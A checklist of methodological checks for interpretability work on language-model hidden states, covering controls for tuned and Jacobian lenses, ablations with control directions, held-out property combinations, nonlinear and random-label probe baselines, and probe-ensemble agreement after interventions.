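- Give a lens states from unrelated texts, or remove everything but its offset. If the output barely changes, it isn't a reading of the state. The tuned lens in Sonnet 4.5's early layers and the Jacobian lens in GPT-2 both had this problem.
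- Test a lens on prompts with a known intermediate answer. Agreement with the final output is a poor substitute, since the lens that predicted the output best in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison was the worst at finding intermediate concepts.
- Remove or swap the direction in the model itself, and do the same with a control direction of equal size. A probe can read information that the model never uses.
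- Hold out whole combinations of properties as well as individual examples. Gray's random forest was perfect on the combinations in its training data and almost always wrong on the missing one.

The following checks are inferences from the findings above:

- Train a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, a later block may still convert the property into a linear form, as in the XOR example. Also give each word an arbitrary label and see how well the probe learns those labels, because states that identify their prompts let a flexible probe learn almost anything.
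- Fit an affine map to individual states, not averages, and measure its error along the probe's own direction. Quemy's much lower share for averages shows how much averaging can hide, and neither of his shares applies to any particular direction.
- Report accuracy separately for common and rare tokens, and for states in dense and sparse regions.
- After an intervention, read the state with several probes trained on different samples of text. If they disagree, the reading isn't reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same training method may settle on the same arbitrary weights each time.
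- Use an unusually low density as a reason to inspect an input, and measure correctness separately. The ARC-Challenge results include many wrong answers to ordinary prompts.
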